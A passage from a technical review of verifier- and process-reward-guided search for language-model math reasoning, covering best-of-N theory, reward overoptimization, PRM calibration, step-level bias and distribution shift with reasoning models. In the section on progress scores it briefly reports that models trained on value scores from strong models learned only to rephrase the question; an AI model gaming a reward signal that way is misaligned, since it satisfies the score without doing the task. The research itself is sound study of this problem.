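With equal noise and a fixed success rate, accuracy keeps rising as candidates are added, far beyond the supposed limit of 2.6. It falls below the generator's own 25% only in the last column, where scores for wrong candidates have twice the standard deviation. The extra noise moves some wrong candidates far up the ranking and others far down, but the search takes the top score, so only the ones that moved up affect its choice.

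Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general condition for best-of-N. Imagine accepting only solutions that score above some threshold. As the threshold falls, the share of correct solutions that pass and the share of wrong ones that pass both rise, and plotting the first against the second gives the verifier's ROC curve. They prove that accuracy on a question depends only on this curve and on the generator's own accuracy, π. As *N* grows, only the strictest thresholds matter, and accuracy approaches

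απ / (απ + 1 − π)

where α is the slope of the curve at its starting point. It measures how much more readily a correct solution passes a very strict threshold than a wrong one does. With π at 25%, a slope of 3 leads to 50% and a slope of ½ leads to 14%. The limit is below one sample exactly when the slope is less than 1, meaning that wrong solutions are over-represented among the very highest scores. Equal normal noise makes the slope infinite, so accuracy heads towards 100%. In the table's last column the slope is zero.

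Average verifier quality doesn't show whether picking the highest score will help, since a verifier can rank most pairs correctly and still have a bad slope at the very top. Results at small budgets don't show it either. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can give identical accuracy at small budgets and diverge completely at large ones, and they observed such a divergence on a GSM8K question. In the last column of the table, a pilot run at width 2 would show a gain of 7 points, and width 4 would then lose 7.

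Other models of selection give similar conditions for doing worse than a single sample. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives an upper limit on accuracy, which is below the accuracy of one sample only if the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. When quality is a matter of degree and the noise is normally distributed, *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) shows that picking the top score achieves the same share of the best possible gain for any pool size. That share equals the correlation between score and quality, so selection does worse than a random draw only if the correlation is negative.

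Even extreme scoring errors don't make selection bring quality below the unselected average, as long as the errors are independent of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied error distributions with heavy tails, in which very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. With these errors, increasingly strict selection brings quality back down to the unselected average, because nearly every top score results from an extreme error. They add that errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice.

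### What the noise explanation leaves out

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used each one to pick the highest-scoring of *n* responses. As *n* grew, the large model's rating of the selected responses first rose and then fell.

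Dalal and colleagues describe that fall as consistent with their mechanism. Gao and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion. They showed that independent normal noise makes the true reward lower than the smaller model predicts, but that the true reward still rises whenever the predicted reward does. A fall must therefore come from a different kind of noise or from another cause.

In guided search, the verifier may consistently score certain wrong steps above correct ones, or its errors may be larger on wrong steps than on correct ones. *UniScale* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. Across 105,840 scored answers to 210 questions, its verifier scored correct answers consistently and wrong answers much more erratically. A correct answer outscored a wrong one in about 81% of random pairs.

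This does not show that selection would do harm. The figures pool many questions, so part of the spread comes from differences between questions, but selection only compares answers to the same question. PRM scores also usually have a maximum of 1. If correct answers already score close to 1, extra noise in the scores of wrong answers mostly lowers those scores, and the last column of the table, which assumes no maximum, overstates the danger.

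### Why selecting at every step presses harder

Guided search exposes the output to any errors the verifier makes more than best-of-N does. Suppose every solution has eight steps. Best-of-5 writes five solutions, or 40 steps, and selects once. A search that generates five candidates at each step and keeps the best also writes 40 steps, but selects eight times.

Suppose further that a solution's score is the sum of eight independent step scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of five complete solutions scores about 3.3 points above the average total, while picking the best of five at every step gives a total about 9.3 points above it. The extra 6 points reflect better solutions if high scores go with correct reasoning, but otherwise they reflect more of whatever else raises the score.

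A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected output and the generator's ordinary output. For each solution, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection makes it, then average over the solutions that selection produces. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for best-of-*K* this divergence is at most

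log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*

The formula is a bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. If selection happens at each of *T* steps, the bound is provably *T* times as large. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses this kind of selection. A scorer picks the best of *K* short blocks of text, and the generator continues from there.

For *K* = 5 the bound is 1.61 − 0.80 = 0.81 nats. Eight such selections allow up to 6.5 nats for the same amount of generated text. Best-of-N would need about 1,760 complete solutions to reach the same bound with a single selection. Eight selections can make a solution up to 5⁸, or 390,625, times as likely as before, compared with at most 5 times for best-of-5.

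The allowance rises further with longer outputs and more candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports bounds for selection after every 16-token block, averaged over replies to a set of conversational prompts. The bounds are 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block, 18.1 with 8 and 27.7 with 16. By comparison, Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 complete responses to a prompt to reach about 10 nats.

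These figures are upper limits, and the actual divergence can be much smaller. If a generator has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples the verifier compares. Mathematical solutions contain many steps that the generator writes almost identically every time, and choosing among five copies of "36 − 8 = 28" changes nothing. The bound is for a search that keeps one prefix, so it does not directly apply to a beam that keeps several.

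How much movement is useful depends on how much the verifier has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse reward models trained on *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, where a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. Under a divergence budget of *D* nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

*s*√(2 min(*D*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

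where *s* is the standard deviation of true quality. Once *D* exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot raise this ceiling. A budget of 0.81 nats reaches that point with less than one relevant comparison (*pM* ≈ 0.6), and a budget of 6.5 nats needs about 320. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a scaling law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in gains. Aouad and colleagues studied reward models trained on preferences between whole responses, so the figure of 320 is only indicative for a PRM trained on step labels.

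## Scores that are wrong in a consistent direction

A consistent error can make selection worse than a random draw, while equal, independent noise cannot. If a verifier reliably gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong step, a search that compares more candidates will find more steps of that kind. The harm depends on whether the error changes the order of the candidates.

### Calibration and ranking

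A verifier that estimates the chance of success is *calibrated* if its scores match how often prefixes succeed. For example, about 80% of the prefixes it scores at 0.8 should lead to a correct answer. *Ranking* is only about which of two prefixes scores higher. The table gives invented scores from three verifiers for the same four prefixes.

| Prefix | True chance of success | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
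| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average error | | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| True chance for the top-scored prefix | | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 (random pick) |

Verifier A overrates every prefix, but a search that uses it still keeps the best ones. Verifier B scores three prefixes exactly and has the smallest average error. But it overrates R, so a search that keeps one prefix has a 30% chance of success, which is worse than picking at random. Verifier C gives every prefix the average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them.

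*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point that best-of-N and beam search need only the relative order of the scores. This is true when each prefix has a single score, but the order may not be enough when a search combines several scores. Suppose a search multiplies step scores, and one solution has scores of 0.72 and 0.72 while another has 1.0 and 0.5. The products are 0.52 and 0.50, so the first solution ranks higher. If the verifier's overconfidence moves every score halfway to 1, the products become 0.74 and 0.75, and the second solution ranks higher, although the order of the step scores has not changed.

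A verifier's overconfidence can harm a search when it is larger for some candidates than for others, when the search combines scores, or when the search uses the score to set a threshold or a budget.

### How far PRM scores exceed success rates

Park and colleagues measured the error in scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM, on 500 MATH problems and 60 problems from AIME, a harder competition. For each problem, a generator wrote eight solutions, then eight continuations from every prefix of each solution. The researchers compared the PRM's score for each prefix with the share of continuations from that prefix that were correct.

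The table shows expected calibration error, which is the gap between average score and actual success rate within each group of similarly scored prefixes, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The two R1 generators are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Generator | MATH: one sample | MATH: error before → after recalibration | AIME: one sample | AIME: error before → after recalibration |
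| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 → 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 → 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 → 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 → 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 → 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 → 0.069 |

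Scores that were too high accounted for 71–92% of the squared error on MATH, depending on the generator, and for 97–99% on AIME.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker generators. Their MATH figures support this, but on AIME the weakest generator had the smallest error and the strongest had the largest. A likely reason is that the weakest generator's attempts were poor enough to score low. It almost never solves an AIME problem, so its error of 0.236 means its prefixes scored only about 0.24 on average.

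Some of the gap also exists because the numbers measure different things. This PRM learned from labels for whether each step is correct, so a correct first line on a very hard problem should get a score near 1, even if the generator will probably fail later.

To recalibrate the PRM, Park and colleagues replaced its output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of the success rate (10%, 50% and 90%), and trained it on rollouts from 500 other MATH problems. For a quantile β, a predicted rate *r* and an observed rate *p*, the loss is

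β · max(0, *p* − *r*) + (1 − β) · max(0, *r* − *p*)

At β = 0.1, an overestimate carries nine times the penalty of an underestimate of the same size, so the true rate exceeds the prediction about nine times in ten. Standard corrections, which apply one fixed adjustment to all scores, worked poorly on AIME.

A verifier can get a low calibration error by always predicting the average success rate, as verifier C does, so the lower errors do not all reflect better discrimination. Llama-3.2-1B succeeds on 0.4% of AIME attempts, so a verifier that always predicted zero would have an error of about 0.004, the same as the recalibrated PRM's.

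### What recalibration changes

Recalibration made a large difference when the score set the sampling budget. If each solution is correct with probability *p*, the number of samples needed to include a correct one with probability *C* is

*N* = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*)

For *C* = 0.99, a question with *p* = 0.5 needs 7 samples and one with *p* = 0.05 needs 90. Park and colleagues estimated *p* by running the PRM on the question alone, then drew the number of samples that estimate required, up to 64. With the original PRM, the average was 1.04 samples per MATH question, so it must have scored nearly every question at 0.99 or more.

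With Llama-3.2-1B, this budget gave 22.8% accuracy, about the same as one sample, while best-of-64 gave 47.6%. The recalibrated PRM's budget of about 41 samples gave 46.2%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the recalibrated budget was about 15 samples and gave 83.7%, compared with 85.4% for best-of-64. The original PRM ranked the solutions in every case, so only the budget differed. Some of the gain came from using the cautious 10% quantile to set the recalibrated budgets, but accuracy often stayed reasonably high with the 90% quantile too.

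The ranking results show how little calibration says about selection. ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, was already fairly well calibrated, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was not. On the same 500 MATH problems, the badly calibrated PRM was much better at choosing solutions:

| Generator | One sample | Best-of-64, Qwen PRM | Best-of-64, ReasonEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
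| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 62.8% |

Beam search with ReasonEval did worse still on the R1 models, even though the scores had been recalibrated. It scored 35% with R1-Llama-8B and 48% with R1-Qwen-7B, about 30 points below one sample. Using the scores to reduce the number of continuations per prefix raised accuracy to 83% and 89%, with about 40% of the generation. The evidence is thin because each search figure comes from one run on 100 problems, while the one-sample figures cover all 500, and the search pruned only every fifth step to save time.

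Other work also suggests that calibration adds little to selection. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined several score predictors, giving more weight to those that fit held-out rollouts and to those with lower scores. On four benchmarks of questions about images, average calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.186. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that another method substantially improved calibration, specifically for PRMs that already rank reliably.

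### Why plausible wrong steps score high

Errors that raise the scores of wrong steps relative to correct ones are more harmful. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to the balance of the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. If steps were independently correct 73.1% of the time, about 15% of six-step solutions would contain no error. Labels also stop at the first error, so a solution that goes wrong at its eighth step contributes seven positive labels and one negative.

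PRM training usually treats each step separately. The loss is −log *s* for a correct step with score *s* and −log(1 − *s*) for a wrong one. Suppose the PRM cannot tell a group of plausible steps apart, and 73% of them are correct. It then minimises the loss by scoring all of them 0.73, including the wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM accepts every wrong step in the group.

Rollout labels can add to the problem by crediting a wrong step when the model repairs the error later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to find continuations that contain these repairs and count them as failures for the original step.

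On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. ReasonEval accepted 78.8% of wrong steps. This bias toward accepting steps is not universal. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its checks, accepted 26% of wrong steps but rejected 48% of correct ones.

Their training method, PRISM, uses pairs of steps that follow the same prefix. Its loss is −log σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋), where *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the scores of the correct and wrong steps and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it trains the ranking directly. Existing PRM800K labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers increased the total to about 220,000 by pairing correct steps with later steps from the same solution, which they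 labelled wrong as the *next* step. This teaches the PRM to reject steps that come too early, but it may also teach it to penalise valid shortcuts.

Retraining cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% and raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Lowering every score by the same amount would also reduce the first error and increase the second, but it wouldn't change beam search, which depends on how steps rank. The ranking seems to have improved, because PRISM had a better trade-off between the two errors across thresholds. The paired loss mattered more than the extra data, since training on an enlarged dataset with the usual loss left 67.0% of wrong steps accepted.

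Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps is worse than rejecting correct ones. In their model of best-of-N, a verifier accepts or rejects whole solutions, which gives a special case of the limit from Dorner and colleagues. The slope is the share of correct solutions accepted divided by the share of wrong ones accepted. For a generator that is right 25% of the time and a verifier that accepts every correct solution, reducing the share of wrong solutions accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% raises the limit from 32% to 41%. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the limit unless the verifier accepts no wrong ones, although Agrawal and colleagues say it only slows progress towards the limit. If the verifier accepts 47.1% of wrong solutions, rejecting 12.7% of correct ones lowers the limit from 41% to 38%. Rejection also does more harm in beam search, which cannot return to a correct prefix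 after deleting it.

Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy in guided decoding by up to 22%. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks they tested (MATH, AIME and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench), including with a Llama generator from outside the PRM's model family. The baseline was beam search with the original PRM, so the gains show that PRISM is a better guide but don't show whether guidance beats unguided sampling. Results were mixed on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step. After the last training round reported for ProcessBench, the combined score (F1) was slightly higher on GSM8K (81.8 to 82.4), about the same on MATH (77.2 to 77.0) and lower on OlympiadBench (66.7 to 64.8).

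### How much better training recovers

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives a clearer view of the gap to unguided sampling, although it does not make the comparison itself. Its method, RSP, predicts two probabilities for each step: *a*, that the step breaks valid reasoning, and *b*, that it repairs invalid reasoning. If the reasoning was valid with probability *v* before the step, the new probability is

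*v*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *v*)*b*

For *v* = 0.9, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.3, this gives 0.885. The intermediate values are trained on step labels, and the last value is trained on whether the final answer is correct. The updates carry this last signal back to earlier steps.

The table shows results on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, which scored 65.8% with one sample. Beam search kept four prefixes. All the verifiers have 4 billion parameters except the Qwen PRM, which has 7 billion and was trained on many more step labels. The last column is the average F1 on ProcessBench.

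| Verifier | Labels | Best-of-N (average, N = 8 to 128) | Beam, 4 continuations | Beam, 8 | Beam, 12 | Finding the first error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PRM | steps | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 56.6 |
| Value model | final answers | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 37.6 |
| Standard PRM, both labels | both | 78.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 61.5 |
| RSP | both | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 65.8 |
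| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | mostly steps | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 70.5 |

Choosing among finished solutions with the same standard PRM scored 10 points higher than taking one sample, while guiding the search with it scored 3.5 to 6 points lower. The one-sample and beam-search figures come from separate experiments, so different sampling settings could account for part of the loss. Those settings could hardly explain the gap of 14 points or more between the two uses of the PRM.

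Better verifier training removed the loss. With RSP, beam search scored 10 to 14 points above a single sample and improved as the number of continuations grew. Most of the recovery came from adding final-answer labels, since a standard PRM trained with both kinds of label also gained about 10 points. RSP's best beam search result was close to its average best-of-N result, so guiding the search added little beyond choosing among finished samples. A smaller RSP verifier, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 68.8% to 70.5%. The paper reports no majority-vote result, so it is unclear whether the best-trained verifier would beat majority voting.

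### Correct steps that make no progress

The value model in the table was much worse than the standard PRM at finding errors but much better at guiding search. It was trained on different solutions, and more of them, so the kind of label may not explain the whole difference. But the two verifiers also had different targets, correctness for the PRM and eventual success for the value model. A step that restates the problem, for example, is correct but doesn't improve the chance of success. Papers use the name PRM for both kinds of verifier. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) targets correctness, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) targets eventual success.

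In the earlier pencil problem, Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 and divides the rest among 4 friends. The search has already produced "3 × 12 = 36 pencils", and the chance of success from there is 0.70. The scores for the next step are made up for illustration.

| Next step | Correctness score | Chance of success after the step | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia starts with 36 pencils | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 |
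| 36 − 8 = 28 are left | 0.96 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 36 ÷ 4 = 9 each | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.65 |

Both scores rank the wrong step last. The restatement ranks first by correctness, because it contains less that could be wrong, while the subtraction ranks first by chance of success. Multiplying step scores doesn't stop restatements from winning, since four restatements at 0.99 each (a product of about 0.96) still outscore two useful steps at 0.96 each (about 0.92). Fadeeva and colleagues' search stalled this way when it kept listing terms of a sequence.

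Some annotation schemes separate useful steps from empty ones. *VersaPRM* (2025) grades a correct step that only repeats earlier information as "OK" instead of "good", and *PRMBench* (2025) scores redundancy separately from correctness. Current PRMs are weak at detecting redundancy. In Agrawal and colleagues' PRMBench results, the original Qwen PRM scored 49.1 on redundancy and averaged 71.0 on soundness. PRISM raised the redundancy score to only 53.5, so a PRM can become much stricter about wrong steps and still reward empty ones.

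Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the score should measure how much a step changes the chance of success, as shown in the last column of the table. They also point out that a model may sometimes need a trivial or repetitive step to reach the answer, so a rule against all restatement could do harm. A progress score gives such a step a value near zero without treating it as an error.

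Ranking by progress and ranking by chance of success can give different results when a search compares prefixes with different histories. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another, on a different prefix, raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A value model ranks the first step higher, while a progress score ranks the second higher. If the search had to finish immediately, the first step would be the better choice. Setlur and colleagues argue for using progress because a small beam also needs to explore, and they found that adding a progress term to the value score improved beam search.

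A score for eventual success can also fail to penalize stalling if it measures the success of a model that is too strong. Such a model can solve the problem whether or not the last step helped, so useful and empty steps both score near 1. When Setlur and colleagues used value scores from strong models as training rewards, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question.

They varied the strength by measuring the success of best-of-*K* instead of a single attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *K* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. If single attempts from two steps succeed 5% and 15% of the time, the gap between the steps is 10 points for *K* = 1, 29 for *K* = 4 and 19 for *K* = 32. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma generator, *K* = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

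## Generators and problems the verifier was not trained on

A verifier is more likely to make consistent errors on text that differs from its training data. In guided search, this distribution shift can arise in three ways. The generator may write differently from the models whose solutions trained the verifier. The problems may be harder than those in the training data or come from another subject. The search may lead the generator into prefixes it would rarely write unaided.

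The clearest test of a change of generator is to use *reasoning models*, which write long solutions that explore several approaches and correct mistakes along the way. On the pencil problem, such a model might write "3 × 12 = 32. Wait, that should be 36" and then finish correctly. If a PRM was trained only on steps up to the first error, its training data included no labels for corrections like this.

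### Seven generators with one verifier

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, paired Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with four standard mathematical models and three reasoning models. At each step, which ended at a blank line, the generator produced five continuations and the search kept the one the verifier scored highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one unguided sample, then for guided search. MinervaMath contains university-level science and mathematics questions.

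| Generator | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH | MinervaMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | standard | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | standard | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | standard | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | standard | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
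| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

The standard models gained in all twelve cases. Their largest relative gain was DeepSeekMath's 8.5 points on MinervaMath, about 75%. The reasoning models lost in eight of nine cases. Their largest relative loss was Qwen3's 4.2 points on MinervaMath, about 12% of the 34% baseline. Dontsov and colleagues report the largest loss as 14%, and rounding of the baseline could explain the difference.

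The ninth case does not fit the paper's conclusion that PRMs consistently fail to improve reasoning models. R1-Llama gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, slightly more than the losses in the other eight cases combined. This is also the only one of the 21 results where guided search beat the coverage of four plain samples (32% here), so something unusual about the setup may have produced the gain.

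Six of the eight losses are under 3 points, and an accuracy near 72% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The agreement in direction is therefore better evidence than the size of any one loss. Dontsov and colleagues also give no majority-vote figures. Their search generates about as much text as five plain samples, so a majority vote over five samples would be a fairer baseline than one sample, and some of the standard models' gains might disappear against that baseline.

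The reasoning models' baselines are also a concern. Park and colleagues got 67.3% from single samples of R1-Llama on the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 54% here. One possible cause of the gap is a length limit that cut off long solutions. In that case, guidance could change accuracy just by making solutions longer or shorter.

Strength alone doesn't explain why the reasoning models benefited less from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Stronger models may leave it less to add, and Qwen2.5-Math, the strongest standard model, did gain little on MATH and MinervaMath. But R1-Llama and gpt-oss both started at only 15% on MinervaMath and lost slightly, while three standard models that started at 10% or 11% gained between 4.7 and 8.5 points.

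An unfamiliar model family does not explain the problem either. Mathstral and DeepSeekMath come from different developers than the PRM, yet they gained more than Qwen2.5-Math did. Like the reasoning models, DeepSeekMath was trained with reinforcement learning, but without a separate thinking phase. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the thinking phase causes the problem, although a single model is weak evidence for that.

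### What the probes found inside the PRM

Dontsov and colleagues then looked for signs that the PRM scores reasoning text by its appearance. They took 12,000 steps from each generator, recorded the PRM's activations at every layer, and fitted a linear model for each layer to predict the final score from that layer's activations. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in scores that the linear model accounts for on steps not used to fit it. An R² of 0 means the linear model does no better than always predicting the average score.

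R² was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network for standard models' text, but it was already above 0.6 at layer 2 of 28 for reasoning models' text. Early layers mostly represent surface properties, such as which words and symbols are present, so Dontsov and colleagues infer that the PRM scores reasoning text by shallow pattern matching.

A high R² at layer 2 means that surface properties correlate with the score, but the PRM may still compute the score from something deeper. Reasoning text mixes different kinds of step, such as "Wait, let me check" and a full calculation. If a good verifier scored these kinds differently, a linear model could predict much of the variation from the type of step alone. Comparing the scores with the true correctness of the steps would separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

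The other probe used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can often interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it. Dontsov and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on 800 million tokens, with 32,768 features each. At layer 15 they looked for features that favour reasoning models' text, using the score

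*a*ᵣ / (*a*ᵣ + *a*ₛ)

where *a*ᵣ and *a*ₛ are the feature's average activations per token on text from reasoning and standard models. A score above 0.7 means that the feature is at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning text. Fifty features passed this threshold and held up in comparisons that had played no part in choosing them. Ten responded to mathematical content or discourse. The other 40 responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters.

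The 80% figure does not establish that formatting drives the bad selections. Both groups of models were solving the same kinds of problem, so the features that best distinguish their text will tend to be stylistic, regardless of how the PRM arrives at its scores. Dontsov and colleagues did not switch off the formatting features to see whether the scores changed. The probes do show that the PRM represents the two kinds of text differently, which is consistent with a distribution shift.

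The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested only one PRM and did not have its full training data. They did not try a different selection rule or a PRM retrained on reasoning text, and they used only one rule for splitting steps.

### Verifiers trained on long reasoning

Other experiments provide some of the missing evidence on retraining. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) first tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Solutions in the first set had no errors, while those in the second contained an error that a later step corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the first set and 88% of the second as correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork's PRM, and 79% and 27% for the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*. A search guided by either of the weaker two would often reject a solution because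 of a mistake that the generator had already fixed.

Yang and colleagues then trained a new PRM on 1.7 million samples of long reasoning. A language model labelled each step after an error as wrong if it built on the mistake, and as correct if it fixed the mistake or started a sound new approach.

The new PRM guided search only slightly better than the others. With eight candidates per step on MATH, search reached 75.0%, compared with 73.8% for the Qwen PRM and 74.0% for Skywork's. The improvement was larger for best-of-64, where accuracy rose from 77.6% with the Qwen PRM to 81.6%. The labels for recovered steps may not be the main reason for the improvement. Another PRM was trained on labels only up to the first error, with extra solutions added to keep the total number of labels the same. It did equally well at best-of-64 on MATH (79.2% each in a smaller comparison), but worse on AIME,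 by two problems out of 30.

They also tested how much the rule for splitting solutions into steps matters. For each AIME problem, they assembled ten solutions from a small R1 model, at most two of them correct, and had each PRM pick one. The Qwen PRM picked a correct solution for 33.3% of problems when steps were split at blank lines and 36.7% when they were split at words such as "reconsider", a difference of one problem. A random pick would succeed at most 20% of the time, so this PRM keeps some ability to judge reasoning text, contrary to the most pessimistic interpretation of the probes. The splitting rule could still matter more in guided search, where it also determines how many selections the search makes.

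*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* comes closest to the missing retraining test because it compares old and new verifiers in the same search. The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. The researchers sampled prefixes from four R1 models of different sizes, had the smallest model complete them, and trained a value model on the outcomes. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems with a budget of 256 generations. A single sample scored 19.4%, and a plain majority vote over 256 samples scored 39.7%.

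| Verifier | Trained on long reasoning? | Weighted vote | Guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | no | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | no | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Reward model trained on pairs | yes | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Value model | yes | 43.2% | 45.7% |

The verifier that Dontsov and colleagues tested did no harm here, but it beat the majority vote by only half a point, well within the error. The value model beat the majority vote by 6 points. Familiarity with the dataset's text explains at most part of that gain, because a reward model trained on pairs of solutions from the same dataset gained less than half as much.

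The search procedure may explain why the old PRM did no harm. The search scored blocks of 4,096 tokens and finished with a weighted vote. A solution of 12,900 tokens, the average length of Yang and colleagues' AIME solutions, would go through three or four selections. With steps of 50 tokens, it would go through about 250, and a misleading score could change the solution at each one.

The value model still did well when guiding larger generators, although its labels measured the smallest model's chance of success. The 14-billion-parameter generator averaged 61.0% with guidance and 59.6% with a vote over 64 samples. But on the 2025 AIME problems, guided search scored 59.6% and the vote scored 67.0%. That gap is about two problems out of 30, so it could be due to chance.

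### Stopping a long search early

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, also found that PRM-guided beam search does not consistently beat methods without a PRM on long reasoning. They attribute this to the expected quality of steps, which either falls from the start of a solution or rises to a peak and then falls.

Their remedy stops the search at the peak, which it detects from the *z-scores* of the PRM's rewards. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average of a group. If the last five rewards were 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, a new reward of 0.75 has a z-score of about −2.5, which is a sharp drop. Because the rule compares each reward only with recent ones, it still works if the PRM scores all long reasoning too high or too low by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues report that the rule beat both standard PRM-guided beam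 search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes.

Distribution shift could explain this. If the PRM learned from short solutions, the later parts of a long solution are least like its training data, and stopping early avoids relying on it there. But the generator may also be making its own solutions worse by continuing. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that further reasoning can overturn a correct answer, with error rates of up to 20.59%. This can happen without a verifier. The Decoder's *study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reported that on more than half of the MATH problems a model got right, the correct solution appeared well before the end. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), the study behind that report, found no substantial improvement in more capable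 models.

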